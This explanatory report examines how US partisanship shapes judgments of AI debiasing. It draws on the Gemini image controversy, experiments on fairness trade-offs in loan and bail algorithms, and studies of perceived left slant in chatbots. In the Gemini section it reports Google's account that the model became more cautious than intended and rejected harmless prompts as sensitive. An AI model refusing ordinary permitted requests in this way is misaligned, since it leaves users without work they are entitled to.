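# How political alignment shapes judgments of AI debiasing, and what makes its oversight credible

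## What does debiasing an AI system mean, and why does its acceptance matter?

Debiasing means changing an AI system, its data or its instructions to reduce a bias. Companies do it to chatbots, image generators, and the software that helps banks and employers choose among applicants. People disagree about which systems are biased and about whether a particular change removes bias or adds it. In the United States, where researchers have gathered most of the evidence, both disagreements often follow party lines.

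### Google's Gemini image generator

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to make pictures of people. Older image generators tended to follow stereotypes, mostly showing doctors as men and nurses as women. Google tuned the new feature to show a range of people. After it went badly wrong, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the company's reasoning in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

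Users had found the same variety in historical pictures. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) reported that Gemini put women and people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope, and sometimes would not depict white people at all. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported similar pictures of the American Founding Fathers. Raghavan attributed the problems to tuning that had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people is plainly wrong, and to the model becoming much more cautious over time than Google intended, so that it rejected harmless prompts as sensitive.

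Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and conservatives accused Google of bias against white people. The office of Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Google in a letter whether it would put factual accuracy ahead of "ideological viewpoints" when it trained its next models. Margaret Mitchell, who had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, argued in Time that the developers had rightly foreseen a risk of over-representing white people but had then handled every request the same way. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thought the affair was hardly about bias. In his view, engineers had tried to make the model less biased and had made a technical mistake.

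Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February. Five days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He was referring to text answers too, but his criticism was partly about the results of a step Google had taken to reduce bias. Google restored images of people in August, at first in English and for paying subscribers. By then, according to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company had done more technical work, improved its test sets and run red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output).

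### Two meanings of "bias"

Pichai could use the word that way because it has two meanings. It can refer to a group disparity, which is a difference in how a system treats or misjudges people of different sexes, races or other protected groups. It can also refer to political slant, which is a systematic tendency for a system's answers to favour one party or ideology. Google set out to reduce a group disparity, and its critics saw political slant in the correction.

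Researchers can measure group disparities. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes two that Smith and her colleagues found. When people wrote to ChatGPT in varieties of English other than standard American or British, its replies scored 9% lower on comprehension and 25% worse on demeaning content. When the researchers asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts, only 16% of the results included women, although women make up 43.9% of financial analysts in the United States. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but findings of group disparity usually take this form.

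The figure on analysts can be compared with the real workforce, and pictures of the Founding Fathers can be compared with the historical record. Pictures of a person walking a dog have no such benchmark, so somebody has to choose whether they should match the population of the United States, the population of the world, or the mix in the training photographs. Google chose its "global user base", in the words of Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk. Even if they agree on every number, people who share that goal will see a disparity corrected, while people who reject it will see the company's politics.

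The strongest argument that debiasing imposes progressive values concerns the choice of target. On this view, a small number of employees decide how society ought to look, build their answer into a product with a very large audience, and override both the user's request and the historical record without telling anyone. Gemini provided some concrete evidence for this charge, and the same complaint later shaped a federal order against "woke AI".

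The opposing charge is that attacks on debiasing protect existing discrimination. Smith made it after the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its scientific partners and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". She argued that calling fairness research ideological is itself a political stance, and that people who take it dismiss measured failures, which hurts those whom the systems already serve badly.

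Both charges have a weakness. An uncorrected model is not neutral, since a generator that shows women as 16% of financial analysts also misrepresents the world. But measuring a gap does not settle how far a company should close it, or whether pictures should show the world as it is or as someone would like it to be. Smith's title therefore overstates what science can settle here.

### Where developers intervene

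Some of the quarrel is about method. Developers can act on a system at several points:

- Training data, the material from which a model learns. A face-recognition company adds photographs of darker-skinned women, whom its software often misidentifies.
- Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. Google tunes Gemini to show a range of people.
- Decision thresholds, the score at which a system approves someone. A bank moves the cut-off for one group so that approval rates come out similar.
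- System prompts, the standing instructions that a company attaches to every conversation. A developer instructs a chatbot to present both parties' positions on a tax bill.
- Output filters, which check a result before the user sees it. A filter blocks a picture that contains a racial caricature.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these methods a company has used. Google blamed fine-tuning for Gemini's image results, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). Mitchell supposed that Gemini had a separate submodule for showing darker skin tones. Albergotti described both fine-tuning errors and guardrails that sit on top of the model.

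The method matters because some of the damage in the Gemini case was probably avoidable. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested prompt-based corrections on two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They could not include Gemini because Google had switched its feature off. They assembled 756 groups of participants in historical events, used Wikipedia to establish the participants' race or sex, and requested pictures with and without a phrase calling for diversity. On average, the phrase lowered factual accuracy by about 11%. With DALL-E 3, the share of racial groups correctly shown as present or absent fell from 65% to under 57%.

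The researchers then had a language model look up who had really been there and add that to the request. The share rose to about 69%, higher than with no diversity phrase at all. So a blanket instruction causes much of the harm. A developer can repair it where there is a record to consult, but there is no such record in the case of the dog walker.

### Perceived legitimacy

Even a well-made correction needs acceptance from people who cannot inspect it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide, and people show it by accepting decisions they dislike. It is separate from accuracy (whether the body's findings are true) and legality (whether the law allows it to act). Google needed nobody's permission to tune its own product, but its critics still objected. A regulator can have all the legal powers it needs while half the public still believes it serves the other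 party.

The same holds for a bias audit, which is a structured test that checks a system for group disparity or political slant and reports the results. People may disbelieve a correct audit if it disappoints their side. An audit that pleases everyone can still be wrong, perhaps because the auditors asked questions that the system happens to answer well.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an AI system is slanted. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot secretly set up to be liberal, conservative or neutral. When dividing a city's funds, Democrats who talked to the conservative version lowered their allocations for education by an average of 5.7% and raised those for veterans by 5.5%, while Republicans who talked to the liberal version lowered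 theirs for public safety by an average of 6.6%. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected by it, though noticing was not randomly assigned. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and was more heavily biased than most commercial products would be. Still, the result is a reason to care about actual slant even when users don't complain.

Perceived slant, the lean that readers report, is itself a problem because a correct answer does little for people who have already dismissed its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to talk Americans out of economic misconceptions after they were warned that it was biased against their party.

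### Why partisans judge the same thing differently

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and choose the methods that seem most appropriate for finding it. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that the search is one-sided. Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only as far as they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Gemini's Vikings gave people who already distrusted Google strong material for such a justification, and figures like Smith's do the same for people who distrust Google's critics.

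Motivated reasoning is hard to demonstrate because two people who start with different beliefs about Google will read Pichai's memo differently even if both want only the truth. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still considered it an open question how to tell motivated reasoning apart from other causes of biased judgment. If experiments on fairness corrections find a gap between Democrats and Republicans, that gap is therefore weak evidence that either side is fooling itself.

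In the hostile media effect, partisans on both sides see the same coverage as biased against them. In the classic demonstration, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in all, about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Sixty-eight students called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 mixed or neutral. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The pro-Arab students gave it an average of 6.7 and the pro-Israeli students 2.9.

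Part of the gap came from different standards. Partisans who think the truth lies almost wholly on their side will find an even-handed report unfair. But the students also disagreed about what they had just watched. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable, compared with 16% for pro-Israeli students. Within both camps, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more hostility, which suggests that informed users may not be easier to satisfy.

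Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues ran pilot studies with supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants still cared much about the election. The Beirut study also had no independent measure of whether the coverage was fair. The neutral students averaged 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view, and the researchers warned against treating them as a standard of truth. So complaints from both parties do not prove that a company's AI system is balanced. Vallone and colleagues expected referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators to face the same reaction, and auditors of AI systems seem likely to face it too.

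A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders support or oppose something, which people use to form their own view. In a 2003 experiment reported in *Party Over Policy*, Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative American students a made-up news report about a state welfare plan. The plan was either more generous or harsher than any real one, and Cohen also varied which party backed it. On a seven-point scale, liberals' support averaged 5.46 when Democrats supported the plan and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives' support averaged 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Once the students knew where their party stood, the content of the plan had no detectable effect of its own on either group's support. The students still said the plan's details were a major influence on their view, and put the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican last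 among the influences.

Cohen expected cues to have the most influence where the merits of a thing are ambiguous, and few voters have a settled opinion on fine-tuning. A senator's letter can shape their opinion of a tool they have never used. An unexpected result from the same experiment may matter for auditors. Students in both camps rated a plan more highly when its backers took a position unusual for their party, as when Republicans supported the generous version.

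Later work suggests that partisans are less influenced by party cues than Cohen's students were. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, with Donald Trump or Joe Biden taking the opposite side. Rand told MIT Sloan (2023) that the leader's position changed people's attitudes but did not lead them to ignore or discount arguments against it. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while encouraging people to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. If that applies to AI, a company would gain more by clearly explaining what it changed than by asking people to keep an open mind.

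## Do Democrats and Republicans want different fairness corrections in algorithms?

Banks, employers and courts use algorithms to score people, for instance on how likely they are to repay a loan or commit another crime. If an algorithm treats one group worse, its developers can correct it, but the correction usually has drawbacks. In American experiments, Democrats choose the correction about twice as often as Republicans do, though the two parties agree on more than this difference suggests.

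### Three ways to approve a loan

Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) use a small example in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* to explain why a fairness correction involves a trade-off. A bank's algorithm estimates each applicant's probability of repaying a loan. The applicants belong to either a regular group or a protected group, and judging by the figures, there appear to be ten people in each. Six people in the regular group and five in the protected group would repay, but the bank can't know which ones.

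At first the bank approves everyone whose probability is at least .55, the most profitable cut-off. This is an equal treatment algorithm, which applies one standard to everyone regardless of group. It approves five of the six creditworthy applicants in the regular group (83%) but only three of the five in the protected group (60%). Overall, it refuses three creditworthy applicants and approves three defaulters, so it makes six mistakes about 20 people and its accuracy is 70%. One standard can give unequal results because income, debts and postal codes are related to group membership.

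An equal impact algorithm is a decision rule that developers adjust to make error or approval rates similar across groups. The bank could lower the threshold to .30 for everyone. It would then approve 80% of the creditworthy applicants in the protected group, but it would also approve more people who go on to default, and accuracy would fall to 55%. Or it could keep the threshold at .55 for the regular group and use .30 only for the protected group. It would then approve 83% of creditworthy applicants in the regular group and 80% in the protected group, with an accuracy of 65%.

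| Threshold | Creditworthy approved, regular group | Creditworthy approved, protected group | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .55 for everyone | 83% | 60% | 6 of 20 | 70% |
| .30 for everyone | 83% or 100% | 80% | 9 of 20 | 55% |
| .55 regular, .30 protected | 83% | 80% | 7 of 20 | 65% |

In the middle row, Mourali and colleagues compare the 80% with 83%, but 83% is the regular group's rate under the old threshold. Their error counts are consistent with either 83% or 100% under the new one. If it is 100%, the bank has given up 15 points of accuracy to narrow the gap from 23 points to 20.

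Separate thresholds do much better on these numbers, but they can give two people with the same score different answers because of their group, and Mourali and colleagues warn that this may bring legal challenges. People may therefore reject a correction for different reasons. One person may object to the goal because they see nothing wrong with the gap. Another may object to the method because it judges people by group. A third may want the gap closed but think that closing it doesn't justify the extra mistakes.

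### What people choose when accuracy falls

Mourali and colleagues studied Americans' preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them. In August 2023, the researchers recruited 1,975 adults, matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person made 12 choices about lending, insurance and healthcare, for a total of 23,700.

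Each time, participants chose between an equal treatment algorithm and an equal impact algorithm that was 5, 10 or 20 percentage points less accurate. A table showed them which group the equal treatment algorithm disadvantaged (women, people of colour or people with disabilities) and by how much. It also showed how serious a refusal would be, whether the loan or treatment was scarce, and which algorithm the company already used.

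Participants chose the equal impact algorithm 53.5% of the time. The probability was .65 when it reduced accuracy by 5 points, .56 at 10 points and .39 at 20. The probability also rose from .47 when the other algorithm was 5% more likely to misclassify the disadvantaged group to .61 when it was 20% more likely. The remaining features changed the probability by a few points at most.

Democrats chose the equal impact algorithm with a probability of .66, independents .54 and Republicans .33. The party gap was much wider than the gap between women and men (.62 and .49) or between Black and White participants (.66 and .54). The researchers didn't tell participants where either party stood, so the gap can't be a response to a party cue in the experiment, unlike the one Cohen found with welfare plans. Participants who thought a just society shares things equally or puts the neediest first were more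 likely to choose equal impact, and those who thought rewards should follow effort or status were less likely to. The researchers analysed party and these beliefs separately, so their figures don't show how much of the party gap the beliefs explain.

Democrats preferred the equal impact algorithm at every setting except a 20-point loss of accuracy. Republicans preferred equal treatment at every setting except a 5-point loss, where they were evenly split. A larger loss of accuracy reduced support for the correction by similar amounts in both parties. A larger disadvantage increased support in both, but less among Republicans. Mourali and colleagues write in their discussion that conservatives came to prefer equal impact when the inequality was large enough, but their results show Republicans evenly split at best. Those results are averages over the other features, however, and Republicans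 may have been more supportive of correcting a large gap when it meant losing little accuracy.

Some participants may not have understood what they were choosing, because "20% more likely to be misclassified" could refer to wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment about loans, with 594 people who had passed a comprehension test, and described the errors as numbers of people. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups.

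The party gap hardly changed. Democrats chose equal impact with a probability of .66 and Republicans with a probability of .34, so confusion about percentages was probably not the cause. But the loss of accuracy affected choices even more than before. The probability of choosing equal impact was .83 when it reduced accuracy by 2 points, .68 at 5 points, .38 at 10 and .15 at 15. That fall of 68 percentage points is about twice the difference between the parties.

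Under the 15-and-15 version, ten fewer women in every hundred are wrongly refused, but ten more men are. So someone who rejected it may have been willing to help the women but not to harm the men.

### Favouring people whom others have mistreated

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested the method more directly in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They surveyed 1,193 US residents, half of them about hiring and half about bail. Everyone read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions and recommended whom to interview or release. Some read nothing more, while others also read that it was equally likely to recommend people from any group, that it favoured historically marginalised groups among people with similar records, or that it favoured historically privileged groups. Participants then rated the algorithm's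 fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it.

The algorithm that treated everyone equally scored best in both settings, and liberals and conservatives rated it alike. Both groups disliked the one that favoured the privileged, liberals more strongly. They disagreed about the one that favoured the marginalised, which the researchers call an affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the equal-treatment algorithm, while conservatives rated it about as poorly as the one that favoured the privileged.

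This split is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. More liberal participants rated the affirmative hiring algorithm significantly higher only on trust and support. For bail, liberals again judged the algorithm that favoured the privileged more harshly, but ratings of the affirmative algorithm did not vary significantly with politics. They differed by race instead, with participants of colour rating it higher than White participants did.

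Americans of both parties like equal treatment as long as nobody mentions that it may leave one group worse off. In the loan example, the bank could not have both one standard and equal results, but an algorithm that is "equally likely to recommend candidates" from any group sounds as if it offers both. When Mourali and colleagues showed participants the resulting gap between groups, opinion divided by party.

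Lima and colleagues propose that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. They draw on a theory that people judge an act wrong when they see someone harming a vulnerable victim, so people who see different victims judge the same act differently. Someone who thinks no group is still disadvantaged has no reason to see an affirmative algorithm as a remedy, and will see it as ordinary discrimination. When the researchers asked which groups came to mind as historically marginalised, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ people. Liberals were more likely to mention most of these groups.

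That fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and the bail results fit less well. Participants in the bail study were even more likely than those in the hiring study to mention racial minorities, yet on average they rated the affirmative algorithm no better than the one that favoured the privileged. Many of them evidently recognised that a group had suffered but didn't want a court's algorithm to give it priority.

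The researchers also tried to change people's opinions of the algorithms. Before describing the algorithm, they had some participants read two paragraphs about how employers or courts had discriminated against some groups and favoured others. They asked other participants only to judge how fair hiring or bail decisions were. Neither step had a detectable effect on what people thought of any algorithm.

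### An explanation that did change minds

A different short text worked much better in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, a study by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers. In July 2020, they surveyed 1,009 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and ethnicity. They asked half the participants whether an algorithm that estimates a defendant's risk before trial should use race, and asked the other half about gender. An algorithm that may not use such information is "blind" to it. Among those given no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind algorithm and 65% the gender-blind one. Many called the use of race immoral.

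Other participants first read a summary of an expert argument that race-blind algorithms overestimate the risk Black defendants pose because they treat identical arrest records as equal evidence of danger. According to this argument, police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go for the same ones, so three past arrests are weaker evidence of danger in a Black man than in a white man. In the passage on gender, the argument was that a gender-blind tool overestimates the risk from women, who commit fewer violent crimes than men.

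After reading this, people on average had no clear preference between the blind tool and the other one. The shift was large for race but smaller for gender, where it was barely statistically significant. The researchers found shifts of similar size among 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. Even people who said classifying defendants by race was wrong in itself shifted, though less than those who cared mainly about results.

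The studies differ in several ways, but the most plausible reason this passage worked when the one about historical injustice failed is what each text explained. Lima and colleagues told people that society had been unfair, which many had already accepted or rejected. The passage on arrests explained how a particular piece of evidence misleads the algorithm and how knowing a defendant's race would help. Participants who came to support the race-specific tool often said that it would predict better, and almost none said that they wanted it to release more Black defendants. They saw it as a way to avoid mistakes, which people in either party can support. McKay's finding that clear information about a policy weakens the effect of party cues is consistent with this explanation.

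Nyarko and colleagues do not report the experiment's results by party, so Democrats may account for most of the shift. Americans' protests that summer against police treatment of Black people may also have contributed to it.

People's first reaction to race in an algorithm seems to depend on whom they expect it to hurt. Nyarko and colleagues told some participants that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants. These participants answered almost identically to those who were told nothing, apparently because most had already assumed this. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans how fair it was for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant. Liberals objected more than conservatives to most of them, including race. Expectations about who will be hurt help to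 explain how liberals can hold this view and still favour an affirmative algorithm, if their objection is to using race against minorities.

In the same survey, people ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, whatever their politics. They thought it fair to use the current charge and past offences, less fair to use crimes committed as a juvenile, and unfair to use age, gender or race.

### Where the parties agree

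The largest of these studies found the least division. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults about either bail or bank loans. Each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers, which could be humans or algorithms. For each decision-maker, they saw the resulting rate of crimes or defaults, and the percentages of low-risk white and minority people who were wrongly jailed or refused loans. The researchers told participants beforehand that a difference between these two percentages raised concerns about discrimination.

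Participants cared most about crime or defaults, then about wrongful decisions against minorities, then about those against white people, and least about the difference between the two groups' rates of wrongful decisions. In the bail scenario, they valued closing a 20-point difference about as much as lowering both groups' rates of wrongful detention by 3 points. These priorities were broadly the same in both parties, and for human and algorithmic decision-makers. The main party difference was that Democrats gave more weight to wrongful decisions against minorities than to those against white people, while Republicans weighed them equally.

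Mourali and colleagues may have found a wide party gap because they asked a different question. Bansak and Paulson's participants had to subtract one number from another to see the gap between groups, though those who spent longer on the survey or had a college degree paid it no more attention than the rest. Mourali and colleagues listed that gap on its own line in a table and had participants choose between two named principles, which may encourage people to take sides. Together, the studies suggest that few people in either party care about equal error rates for their own sake. They seem to object to wrongly jailing or refusing someone, so a correction that reduces those mistakes for one group without increasing them for another should appeal to both parties.

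People give fairness more importance when asked directly than they do in their choices. About a quarter of Bansak and Paulson's participants named equal error rates as the most important goal, more than named a low overall rate of wrongful decisions, but their choices didn't reflect this ranking. Any poll that asks about fairness without mentioning trade-offs therefore calls for caution.

Some Republicans will accept a loss of efficiency for the sake of fairness, at least when the method doesn't involve ranking individuals by group. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues studied GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps and advertises through Google. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the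 people the advertisements brought in. Reaching one Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching three or six English speakers, depending on how the service bid for advertising space. At the higher price, a day's budget spent entirely on English advertisements brought in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers. The same budget spent entirely on Spanish advertisements brought in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers.

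The researchers showed Democrats and Republicans six ways to split the budget, two at a time. Among the 626 who saw the real prices, about 27% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans preferred the split that enrolled the most people. The rest were willing to enrol fewer people to reach more Spanish speakers. With only about 150 Republicans at each price, 47% is not statistically distinguishable from half, so it is safer to say Republicans were divided. Some Republicans also preferred to enrol English speakers when the researchers reversed the prices, so the 47% includes people who wanted something other than efficiency.

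Opinions changed when the researchers asked about individuals. When asked to choose between one Spanish-speaking applicant and several English-speaking ones, most people in both parties chose the English speakers. They apparently disliked leaving a community out of a programme more than they liked choosing one of its members over three other people.

Conservatives and liberals also react similarly when a system plainly fails. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025), a nationally representative sample of American parents judged an algorithm that chose which pupils would get a tutor. At first, 62% of liberals but only 32% of conservatives thought the algorithm fairer than letting parents request a tutor. All the parents then learned that it had no past records for children who moved around a lot, often from poorer families, and that it never recommended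 those children. Among parents who had thought the algorithm fairer, about 39% of liberals and 36% of conservatives now advised against using it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Polls on rules against algorithmic discrimination show broad support too. The Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition that campaigns for such rules, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 adults in May 2026. Going by its summary of the questions, 75% thought that a company should have to show that the AI it uses to decide on jobs, loans or housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability, including 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans. Preventing uses of AI that would discriminate by income, race or gender had the support of 82% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. Testing systems for racial and gender bias before use, as some bias audit laws already require, had the support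 of 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. The parties differed more in how strongly they felt. On the requirement to prove that systems do not discriminate, 63% of Democrats were strongly in favour, compared with 43% of Republicans.

People can understand "discriminate" in these questions in different ways. A Republican can support the first rule because it would forbid a bank to use separate thresholds for different groups, while a Democrat can support it because it would forbid a single threshold that turns away more creditworthy applicants from one group. None of the questions, as summarised, mentions a drawback. The poll is good evidence that most people in both parties want someone to check these systems, but only weak evidence that they would accept the same correction.

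### Goal, method or price?

Lost accuracy explains little of the partisan divide over corrections. As a correction becomes less accurate, support for it falls at much the same rate in both parties. A more accurate correction would therefore gain support on both sides without bringing the parties closer together, though the added support could still decide whether a proposal has a majority. Participants in these experiments had to accept the loss of accuracy as fixed, but real developers can sometimes reduce it, as Wan and colleagues did for image generators by looking up who had been present at an event.

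Democrats and Republicans differ partly over the goal. Almost nobody defends a system that favours the privileged, and about half of Republicans would give up some food stamp enrolments to reach a neglected group. But Democrats were about 20 points more likely to accept that trade-off in Koenecke and colleagues' survey, and they also respond more strongly to a growing gap between groups.

The method probably explains more. In the same survey, Koenecke and colleagues found that 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans supported affirmative action in the workplace. This 44-point gap is more than double the gap over the advertising budget. The two questions differ in other ways too, since people may fear losing a job to affirmative action, while few expect to lose anything when a charity changes its advertisements. Still, the pattern matches the hiring experiment, where conservatives objected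 to an algorithm that favoured people because of their group.

Mourali and colleagues' 33-point gap can't be divided up in this way because they described the equal impact algorithm as one that makes adjustments to equalise results, without specifying which adjustments. A Republican who rejected it may have been picturing separate thresholds for men and women. An experiment that offered the same approval rates and accuracy, once through a single standard and once through separate ones, would show how many Republicans object to closing the gap between men and women and how many object only to the method.

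## Do both parties see political slant in chatbots, and does reducing it win trust?

Disputes about loan and bail algorithms concern group disparities, while complaints about chatbots are more often about political slant. In the largest independent study, both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the leading chatbots leaned left. Telling the chatbots to be neutral made them seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. But other experiments suggest that increased trust is weak evidence that a correction has worked.

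### Asking readers to judge

Researchers have often measured slant by giving chatbots political quizzes, which is not how most people use them. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead asked readers to judge ordinary answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The topics included the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) lists one of the questions as whether the United States should significantly increase the federal minimum wage or leave it unchanged.

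The researchers then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without the models' names. Each person made 18 judgments, for a total of 180,126. As Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, participants said which of the two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then in which direction. The researchers averaged these judgments to give each model a slant score, with negative numbers for a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored -0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored -0.02.

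The simplest way to read such a score is to count each judgment of a Democratic slant as -1, no slant as 0 and a Republican slant as +1. On that reading, for every hundred judgments of o3, 17 more found a Democratic slant than a Republican one. Many readers may have seen no slant. Still, readers thought o3 leaned left on 27 of the 30 topics and was neutral on the rest, while they thought Gemini was neutral on 21, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three.

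The zero point on this scale is whatever American readers in 2025 considered neutral. Hall argues that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so there is nothing better to measure against. But with this baseline, a model's score can change because public opinion has moved, even if its answers stay the same.

### What Democrats saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, readers in both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Some of these slants must have been faint, because Harrison reports that the average scores for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

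Many Democrats thought that the answers favoured their own side, which simple party loyalty doesn't predict. If they had reacted like the students who watched news about Beirut in Vallone and colleagues' study, they would have found the answers too conservative. The Democrats also weren't reacting to a company's reputation, since they didn't know who had made each model.

The most likely explanation is that the answers did lean left, and that readers of either party could recognise it. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. A Democrat who opposes the death penalty could agree with it and still notice that it left out the arguments on the other side.

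There are other possible explanations. The researchers asked people to look for bias, and anyone who has heard politicians complain about "woke AI" would expect a chatbot to lean left. Democrats and Republicans could share that expectation. The hostile media effect also seems to depend on strong feelings about the subject, and someone comparing two paragraphs about school vouchers for a survey may not feel that their side is under attack.

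The remaining gap between the parties also has at least two possible causes. Republicans may be quicker to see hostility, or they may put the political centre further to the right. The slant scores don't show which explanation is correct.

### Which company's models lean furthest?

Published accounts of perceived slant differ, mostly because they describe different models. In the results released in May 2025, readers perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second, despite its stated commitment to unbiased answers. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall later described a newer run that covered the major models released by late summer 2025. xAI's Grok came out as the most left-leaning in that run. Republicans again saw more slant than anyone else, but Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models.

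The order changed again in 2026, when the Washington Post tested six models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's models had the least slant in that test and in both of the Stanford runs. The Post didn't use the Stanford method, and method can even change the direction of the result. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations put Grok among the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. Any claim about which chatbot is most slanted therefore needs to include the model version, date and method.

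### Telling a model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a simple form of debiasing. They added an instruction to take a neutral stance, often called a neutrality prompt, and had people judge the new answers. With this instruction, a Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments for and against it and a statement that the states remain divided. Across topics, the neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides".

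Readers saw less slant in these answers, thought they were better and were more inclined to trust them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

The change had less effect on Democrats, who had seen less slant to begin with, and the researchers attribute the increase in interest to Republicans. But there is no sign that Democrats resented the change. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher in quality, even compared with answers that leaned towards their own party. This isn't conclusive, because people who like an answer may be less likely to call it slanted. Still, a company can probably make its chatbot more neutral to win over Republicans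 without losing Democrats.

A larger problem is that a neutrality prompt makes answers sound more ambivalent, and some questions don't deserve an ambivalent answer. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall cites this as an example of what goes wrong when developers put neutrality ahead of everything else.

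The researchers mostly chose questions whose answers depend on values, and they don't believe their participants were mistaking facts for slant. But they caution that a correct answer may look slanted and an incorrect one neutral. Hall thinks readers might see bias even in the tone of a chatbot that claims to give only facts.

Facts and values can be hard to separate, as in the question about new tariffs. Whether to protect American industry is partly a matter of values, but who pays for a tariff is a question for economists. In 2025 a Republican president was raising tariffs, so an accurate account of their costs to consumers could have looked like support for the Democrats. A developer who trained the model until nobody perceived a slant might also train it to leave out accurate information about those costs.

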